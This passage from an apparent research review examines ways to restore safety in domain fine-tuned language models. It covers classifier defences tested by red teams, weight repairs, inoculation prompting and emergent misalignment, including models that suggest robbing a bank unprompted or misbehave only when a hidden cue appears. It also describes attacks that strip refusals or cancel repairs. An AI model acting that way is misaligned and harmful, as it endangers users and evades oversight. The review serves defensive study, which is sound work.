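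The final system saves compute by checking in two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's activations, monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial that monitored production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only trigger another check, but an attack it misses never reaches the classifier.

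| System | Compute, relative to older system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system, which refused 0.073%. Some of the security gain could also be due to luck. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate.

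The experiments with different pairs of classifiers are more useful for other services. On a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, two external classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with an external classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's also lowered attack success much more than averaging the two external classifiers' scores. A service that already has a guard model may therefore gain more from adding an activation probe than from adding another guard model, provided the probe still works after domain fine-tuning.

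### Costs

The table compares the costs of fixes that leave the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged with those of two weight repairs, SPECTRA and NeWTral, explained below. "No figure" marks a missing measurement. The memory estimates for guard models assume two bytes per parameter.

| Method | Setup | Extra memory | Added delay or compute | Access required | When the domain model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
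| PTST | Fine-tune without the safety prompt | No extra model | About 80 more words per request with Meta's prompt; delay: no figure | Fine-tuning and deployment templates | Leave the prompt out of fine-tuning again and retest |
| Open guard model | Choose hazards and threshold; time: no figure | About 2 GB for 1 billion parameters, 16 GB for 8 billion | No figure | Text only | Retest the guard with the new model |
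| Probe and classifier | Train both on labelled exchanges; time: no figure | No figure | About 1% more compute on Claude Opus 4.0 | Text and activations | Retrain or recheck the probe |
| SafeDecoding | Under a minute to train the helper | One LoRA module; size: no figure | 3–7% more time per token | Token probabilities and control of sampling | Train a new helper |
| HyperSafe | Under a minute per model, once the hypernetwork exists | 3–4% more parameters | No figure | Activations | Generate a new side network from 50 prompts |
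| CAST | Under an hour for most published experiments | A few vectors; size: no figure | No figure | Reading and changing activations | Recompute the vectors and retune |
| SPECTRA | Compute the edit and tune it; time: no figure | None | None | Weights of both the original and domain models | Repeat the edit and domain tests |
| NeWTral | About 9 minutes per adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, once the translator exists | None | None | Adapter weights and a translator for the same base model | Translate the new adapter and repeat domain tests |

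The 1% figure is not a good guide for a hospital, because Anthropic's second-stage classifier is much smaller than Opus and runs on only a small share of traffic. A hospital that puts an 8-billion-parameter guard in front of an 8-billion-parameter medical model would roughly double the memory needed for weights and run the guard on every request.

Weight repairs have the lowest running costs because they add no computation when the model runs, but each update of the domain model means repeating the repair and the specialist tests. An external guard only needs retesting after an update.

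### SPECTRA

SPECTRA is the repair by Chhabra and colleagues that writes a refusal direction into a fine-tuned model's weights. It works in three steps:

1. The developer computes the refusal direction *r* from the original chat model.
2. The software runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and records the outputs of a weight matrix *W*. It finds the directions in which these outputs are largest. *Π* is a projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions.
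3. It replaces *W* with *W* + *αrrᵀΠW*, where *α* sets the strength of the edit.

For an input *x*, the original output is *h* = *Wx*. Multiplying the edited matrix by *x* gives *h* + *αr*(*rᵀΠh*), which Chhabra and colleagues write as:

*h* + *βr*, with *β* = *αrᵀΠh*

This proves that the edit acts like activation steering whose strength, *β*, depends on the input. Unlike CAST, SPECTRA changes the strength continuously and needs no detector at run time.

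The proof doesn't establish that *β* is large for harmful prompts and small for harmless ones. Chhabra and colleagues checked this on the medical Llama 2. At the last token of the prompt, the edit's response was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, but four tokens earlier the responses were nearly the same. The projection also keeps about half of the 4,096 dimensions in the medical and financial Llama models and three quarters in the legal one, so harmless prompts could easily produce outputs that fall partly within the space it keeps.

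The formula also implies that SPECTRA amplifies a signal the model already has. If *rᵀΠh* is zero, the edit does nothing, and if it is negative, the edit pushes the model away from refusal. SPECTRA therefore suits models in which fine-tuning has weakened the signal without removing it, as Chhabra and colleagues found in the medical Llama 2.

The table shows results before and after the edit, in percent. The second ASR column covers the automated GCG attack, and the last column gives accuracy on tests in the model's field.

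| Model | ASR, harmful requests in its field | ASR, GCG | Specialist accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | PubMedQA 77.5 → 77.5; MedMCQA 41.7 → 41.7 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | Abercrombie 28.4 → 29.4; Hearsay 65.2 → 63.0 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | FinanceBench 66.7 → 70.0 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | PubMedQA 95.5 → 95.5; MedMCQA 52.5 → 52.5 |
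| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | FinanceBench 68.0 → 66.7 |

SPECTRA worked very well on the financial Gemma and both medical models. But on the financial Llama 2, it improved results on harmful financial requests by about two of 142 prompts, and two other attacks succeeded just as often as before. The developers tuned the strength and size of the projection for each model, so another team may not get results as good on the first attempt.

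Accuracy on the specialist tests changed very little, but those tests cover only part of what a professional needs. The financial Gemma lost 5 points on BoolQ, a reading test. On a test of following earlier instructions through a conversation, its score fell from 29.4% to 13.0%, while the medical Gemma's rose from 10.1% to 23.5%. All the models did poorly on the conversation tests and the changes had no consistent direction, so they may be mostly noise. A company that deploys a repaired model in long consultations should still test how well it follows earlier instructions.

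### NeWTral

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, address a company that has downloaded a finished LoRA adapter and has neither the data behind it nor a set of safety examples. Their system, NeWTral, translates the adapter's weights into safer ones:

1. A publisher trains pairs of adapters on the same domain data, adding safety examples for one adapter in each pair.
2. The publisher trains two networks to turn the unsafe adapter's weights into weights like those of its safe partner. One makes small changes that preserve knowledge. The other makes larger changes that usually add more safety but can destroy much of the specialist skill.
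3. A third network, the router, uses simple statistics of each weight matrix to choose a number *g* between 0 and 1. If the cautious network outputs *S* and the aggressive one outputs *A*, the repaired matrix is (1 − *g*)*S* + *gA*.
4. The company runs the finished translator once on its adapter, with no further training.

Arazzi and colleagues tested seven base models and eight fields, including medicine, law and finance. The average ASR fell from about 70% to 13%. They report 88% "knowledge retention", but this measures how closely the repaired model's answers resemble those of the unrepaired one. Accuracy is more informative, and it fell by 3.7 points on average. The loss ranged from zero on Gemma-2-9B to 8.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, though each model answered only 160 questions.

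A developer who still has the domain data can do better than NeWTral by including safety examples in the adapter's training from the start. In a comparison of repairs, adapters trained this way had an ASR of 2.0%, against 10.5% for NeWTral, with almost identical knowledge retention. NeWTral is mainly useful when that training is impossible.

The results also don't transfer directly to fine-tuned chat models, which are the usual case. Arazzi and colleagues attached their adapters to base models without safety training, so the translator added refusals that those models never had. A company using a chat model would need a translator trained on adapters for that model.

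They also tested 14 adapters that other people had shared on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Some served ordinary purposes, while others gave risky financial advice or were built to remove refusals. Across 1,000 harmful prompts, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters became safer and two became less safe, by 4 and 6 percentage points. The financial-advice adapter improved most, from 63% to 16%.

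The effect was much smaller than on the team's own adapters. The translator changes only matrices of particular shapes, and the two adapters that got worse had many matrices of other shapes. The team also tested five of the 14 adapters on base models, although they were made for chat models. Even when the average improved, the repair made some answers worse. A guard model's labels changed from harmful to safe for 207 responses and from safe to harmful for 61. The share of empty or garbled answers to harmless questions in the adapters' fields stayed at 6.1%, but that doesn't measure whether the answers were correct.

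NeWTral also relies on the adapter's publisher not trying to defeat it. When the researchers optimised an adapter to cancel the translation, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, against 2.5% without this attack. They advise against using NeWTral in place of run-time safeguards.

Arazzi and colleagues compared the weight changes that made adapters safe in different fields and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, so the changes were almost unrelated. They conclude that no single fixed correction to the weights can repair every adapter. This seems to contradict SPECTRA, which uses one refusal direction for each original model, but that direction describes activations, and the resulting weight change also depends on the fine-tuned matrix. Arazzi and colleagues' own repair moved activations on harmful prompts strongly along the base model's refusal direction, so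 different weight changes can produce a similar change in activations.

### A repair without gradients

Latif and colleagues' method, ESPG, changes the weights through a slower search. It makes 30 randomly altered copies of a model and scores their answers. It then moves the weights toward the changes that scored well, while pulling them back toward their starting values to limit damage. On VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, ESPG lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%. Mathematics accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a loss of one problem in 200.

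ESPG needed only 30 training prompts, but the search generated 90,000 answers, and another model had to judge them all. The result comes from one training run, and the same judge model scored both the training and the test. Latif and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from excessive caution. The study includes no medical, legal or financial model.

### Which kind of repair preserves more skill

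In the closest direct comparison, Chhabra and colleagues tested four weight edits, as well as CAST and plain steering, for false refusals on five domain models.

| Method | Changes the weights? | Average rise in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | Yes | 0.2 points |
| ROSI | Yes | 7.5 points |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | 15.0 points |
| Steer2Edit | Yes | 20.1 points |
| CAST | No | 61.9 points |
| Plain activation steering | No | 94.0 points |

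Every weight edit did better than both steering methods. But the comparison doesn't report the rival methods' specialist accuracy or ASR, and it leaves out safety prompts, guard models and HyperSafe. CAST may also have been poorly tuned. The comparison is good evidence that avoiding weight changes doesn't guarantee fewer false refusals, but weak evidence about which method a hospital should choose.

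Across separate studies, neither these safeguards nor weight repairs consistently preserve task performance better. PTST lowered Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics by about three points and HyperSafe lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, while strong activation steering more than halved Phi-3 Mini's accuracy. Among weight repairs, SPECTRA left medical exam scores unchanged, NeWTral lowered scores by a few points, and OneShot lowered them by about 15. These studies used different models and tests, so the losses aren't directly comparable.

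Filters have an advantage in preserving the domain model's skill. If a guard or HyperSafe lets a request through and doesn't block the answer, the user gets what the domain model wrote. Any loss of usefulness comes from blocked requests, which the developer can count and reduce by changing the filter. Safety prompts, decoding methods and steering can change the answer, as weight edits can. A developer who mainly wants to preserve tested specialist answers should therefore try a filter first, provided its false-refusal rate on professional questions is acceptable.

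To compare the two groups properly, researchers would need to start with one medical model, fine-tuned with several seeds, and apply PTST, a guard, SPECTRA and retraining with safety examples separately. They should then test each version on the same harmful medical requests, alarming but legitimate questions from clinicians, and open-ended clinical tasks.

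## Whether harmful capability remains in the model

A guard model can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user, and a safety prompt can keep the model from writing it. Neither changes what the model could write without these safeguards. The harmful capability can therefore remain latent, meaning that the model doesn't show it in normal use but can still produce the behaviour under other conditions. How much this matters depends on what the capability is and who can access it.

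### Knowledge, willingness and specialist detail

A fix could leave harmful knowledge in the model. This knowledge mostly comes from the first round of training on general text. A chat model that refuses to explain how to poison someone may still have learned a lot about poisons from textbooks and news reports.

Domain fine-tuning can then make the model more likely to use this knowledge. Llama 2, for example, complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Maths problems contain nothing about malware or phishing, so the information in the extra harmful answers must already have been in the model.

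Domain data could plausibly also make a model's harmful answers more specific, though the evidence is thin. A medical model could learn doses and drug interactions that a general model knows only vaguely and that a poisoner could use. The MedHarm tests did not show this effect. About 78% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers contained concrete instructions, compared with 94% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though Llama gave only about 18 unsafe answers.

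### The argument that weight-free fixes only cover the problem

The main objection to fixes that leave the weights unchanged is that the model is as unsafe as before once someone removes the fix. The same Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on maths, had an attack success rate of 1.08% with PTST's safety prompt and 11.00% with its training template.

The same objection applies to the other fixes. A guard model does not change the domain model behind it, and safety-steered decoding and run-time activation steering work only while the software applies them. On this view, these methods hide the damage that fine-tuning caused without repairing it.

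The numbers support the factual part of this argument, but a model can depend on its prompt without domain fine-tuning. The original Llama 2 was also safer with the safety prompt, and fine-tuning widened the gap between the two prompts from about 3 to about 10 percentage points. The wider gap is a practical problem only if someone can run the model without the prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, similarly makes the model's behavior depend on the prompt. It is meant for training data that teaches a useful skill together with an unwanted trait. The developer requests the trait in the training prompts but not at deployment.

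*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the method on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals.

They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish answers unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it answers in general. A test with insecure code supports this. An instruction mentioning that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented wider misbehaviour, while a very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

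Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data: code that cheats on its tests, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, maths answers that flatter the user, and toxic Reddit replies. They compared it with PTST, which they implemented by adding an instruction against the unwanted behaviour only at test time. The better inoculation prompts beat PTST in all four settings. Even the best of seven test-time warnings that the user might be wrong reduced flattery only slightly.

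PTST's poor results here fit Yi and colleagues' finding that it becomes less effective as the share of harmful training data rises. Most of Wichers and colleagues' experiments used data that showed the unwanted behaviour throughout. But a hospital that fine-tunes on accurate records may have no unwanted trait to name in the training prompts. The results therefore don't establish that inoculation would work better than PTST for a typical domain model.

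Inoculation can also depend on small details of wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". The developer also has to know about the unwanted trait in advance, so the method can't be used for problems nobody has noticed.

The unwanted trait remains in the model after inoculation and can return. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow instructions that requested the unwanted behaviour. One of the two also complied more often with general harmful requests. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well with no system prompt, but the system prompt "You write secure code" brought back some of the malicious behaviour.

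### How far this applies to PTST

PTST and inoculation both use different prompts in training and deployment, and both can leave unwanted behaviour in the weights. PTST leaves the safety prompt out of training and adds it at deployment, so the model becomes less safe when that prompt is missing. Inoculation adds a request for bad behaviour to the training prompt, so the model is usually safe without a special prompt but becomes unsafe when the prompt contains certain text.

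A missing safety prompt is much easier to guard against than a sentence that might bring back an inoculated trait, because a service can automatically check every request for the prompt but can't list every such sentence.

The inoculation results support the idea that a model can behave well under one prompt and still retain the bad behaviour, but they don't show that an innocent sentence such as "You write secure code" would defeat PTST. To test that, researchers would need to keep the safety prompt in place and add many different customer instructions after it, including some that resemble the training data.

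### Misbehaviour after training on bad advice

Domain data can do more damage if the advice in it is wrong. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This differs from complying with harmful requests because the model suggests harmful things that nobody asked for.

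In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad professional advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and gave each copy 44 test prompts, most of which were unrelated to the training field.

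The models trained on correct advice behaved normally, while those trained on wrong advice in any of the fields misbehaved broadly. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, for example, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. This is worrying for a hospital or law firm, because staff checking the data are more likely to miss subtle errors.

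The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Lost refusals therefore can't fully explain it, and restoring them may not be enough to fix it. A filter that checks only prompts would be a poor defence, since the user's question may be harmless. An output filter would be more likely to detect a suggestion to rob a bank.

These experiments exaggerate the risk for most organisations, because every answer in the bad datasets was wrong. When the team mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. Training on real human-written data caused broad misbehaviour only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

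Researchers disagree about why fine-tuned models misbehave. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They found that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts whose internal representations were closest to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They also found no general misalignment direction that transferred between models.

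If Li and colleagues are right, users of a badly trained medical model face more risk than general safety tests suggest, because medical questions resemble the training data most. Building one steering vector that corrects every model would also be difficult.

Stopping training earlier may help, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the intended task before they become broadly misaligned. However, Lyu and colleagues found that, with harmless maths data, accuracy and compliance with harmful requests generally rose together. The two studies measured different kinds of harm, so early stopping could prevent emergent misalignment and still leave a model too compliant with harmful requests.

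### Tests that include cues from the training data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested whether three common remedies remove this misbehaviour or only make it appear less often. The remedies were mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation. They asked the models general questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", then asked again with some feature of the training data added to the prompt.

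In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on Qwen2.5 models. They trained separate models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and extreme-sports advice, always with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The table shows how often models in the two studies gave misaligned answers. The studies used different judges, so the rates are comparable only within each row.

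| Model and training | Cue added to the test | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip, in a question about boredom | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | The same formatting request | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
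| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | The same formatting request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bad advice with inoculation | The inoculation instruction | 1.2% | 48.1% |

Mixed data gave the most troubling results. When only a fifth of the data was bad, GPT-4o passed the ordinary test but gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when asked for a particular format. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better, leaving 0.41% of answers misaligned. That rate is low, but a test without cues like this format request could miss it, which qualifies the finding by Wang and colleagues that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by insecure code.

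The 48.1% in the last row is harder to interpret, because an ordinary model might also give some malicious answers to a prompt that openly asks for them. Dubiński and colleagues' tests with innocent prompts are more informative. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not.

Similar wording only partly predicts these failures. Kwon and colleagues compared the activations that each test prompt produced with the average activations on the training examples. For the 7-billion-parameter model, activation similarity correlated with the rate of misbehaviour at 0.89, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. A developer with access to activations could use activation similarity to choose which system prompts to test first. This correlation doesn't prove that similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

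Two changes to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with inoculation on wrong trivia answers. Under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1.

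For a medical service, ordinary patient questions in the usual template may be the strongest cues for misbehaviour. A developer who suspects errors in the training data should test the model in that template on questions from the same field, with and without the safety prompt. None of these studies tested PTST on a model trained on bad medical, legal or financial advice, so it is unclear how well a safety prompt would suppress this kind of misbehaviour.

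### Safety training leaves capability in place too

Supporters of fixes that leave the weights unchanged can reply that retraining a model for safety doesn't remove harmful capability either. Safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse, and further fine-tuning can undo this, as it does in domain models.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of how well safeguards survive changes to a model's weights or internal activations. They tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and persuasiveness, and counted a change only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test.

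For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Early tests on two larger models gave similar results. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, though by less. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, and none of them withstood all the attacks. One did somewhat better than the rest, but that training had already cut its score on the knowledge test by more than half.

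The limit on lost ability is important because, without it, some models complied with almost every request but had lost most of their general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model looks very dangerous on a test of refusals, but the instructions it gives may be useless.

Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that work through refusal. Another approach tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its pretraining data. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't do this because pretraining is already finished. It would also be difficult for medicine, where a model needs to know about overdoses to help prevent them.

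Neither retraining nor fixes that leave the weights unchanged usually remove the harmful capability, but retraining is harder to bypass. Someone who has the weights can omit a safety prompt by accident, while undoing safety training requires a further training run or changes to the model's internals. A retrained model also keeps refusing harmful requests when a new user loads it with default settings, whereas a model that relies on an external guard may not.

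### Where the difference matters

**On a hosted service**, users can send messages but can't change the prompt template, the guard or the weights. Harmful capability left in the model is a risk only if a message can elicit it, for example through a jailbreak or a request that the guard misses. A fix that leaves the weights unchanged can work well, provided the company treats the software around the model as part of the safeguard. If an update accidentally dropped PTST's safety prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 2 would comply with about ten times as many DirectHarm4 requests. The company could catch this by regularly sending a few test requests through the live service.

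Developers who release a model's weights can no longer enforce a prompt template or guard model. They can recommend both, but recipients can ignore them. Hossain and colleagues point out that repairs during or after fine-tuning also depend on central control, which developers lose once other people can modify the model.

The added risk depends on who receives the model. A malicious user gains little when a Llama model loses its refusals in fine-tuning, because they could remove the refusals from the public original. But they might gain specialist knowledge from the domain data, especially if that data was private. A careless recipient, such as a small clinic that downloads the model and runs it without a safety prompt, is more exposed to the model's greater willingness to comply with harmful requests. Repairing the weights could help the clinic considerably, even though it wouldn't stop a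 determined attacker.

When another company builds the model into its own product, it can unintentionally remove the safeguards. For example, an insurer might take a hospital's model, replace the system prompt and require every answer in a fixed format. Replacing the prompt could remove PTST's protection. If some of the original training data was bad, the new format could also happen to match it, as the Python format did in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. The insurer is unlikely to discover these risks from the model alone, so the hospital should pass on the training template, the safety prompt and a description of the data. If the insurer instead connects to a service the hospital runs, the hospital can keep its own prompt and guard in place.

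**Further fine-tuning by a customer** changes the model that the developer tested. Harmless new data can weaken refusals again, and a customer who includes the safety prompt in every training example could lose most of PTST's benefit. Any guard or activation detector also needs retesting with the new model.

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can check the customer's data, control the template and repeat the safety tests before making the model available. Checking the data isn't enough, because customers can disguise harmful training data to get past moderation, as Hossain and colleagues note. The safety tests should therefore include prompts that resemble the customer's data. If the customer downloads the weights and fine-tunes them elsewhere, the customer becomes responsible for all of this.
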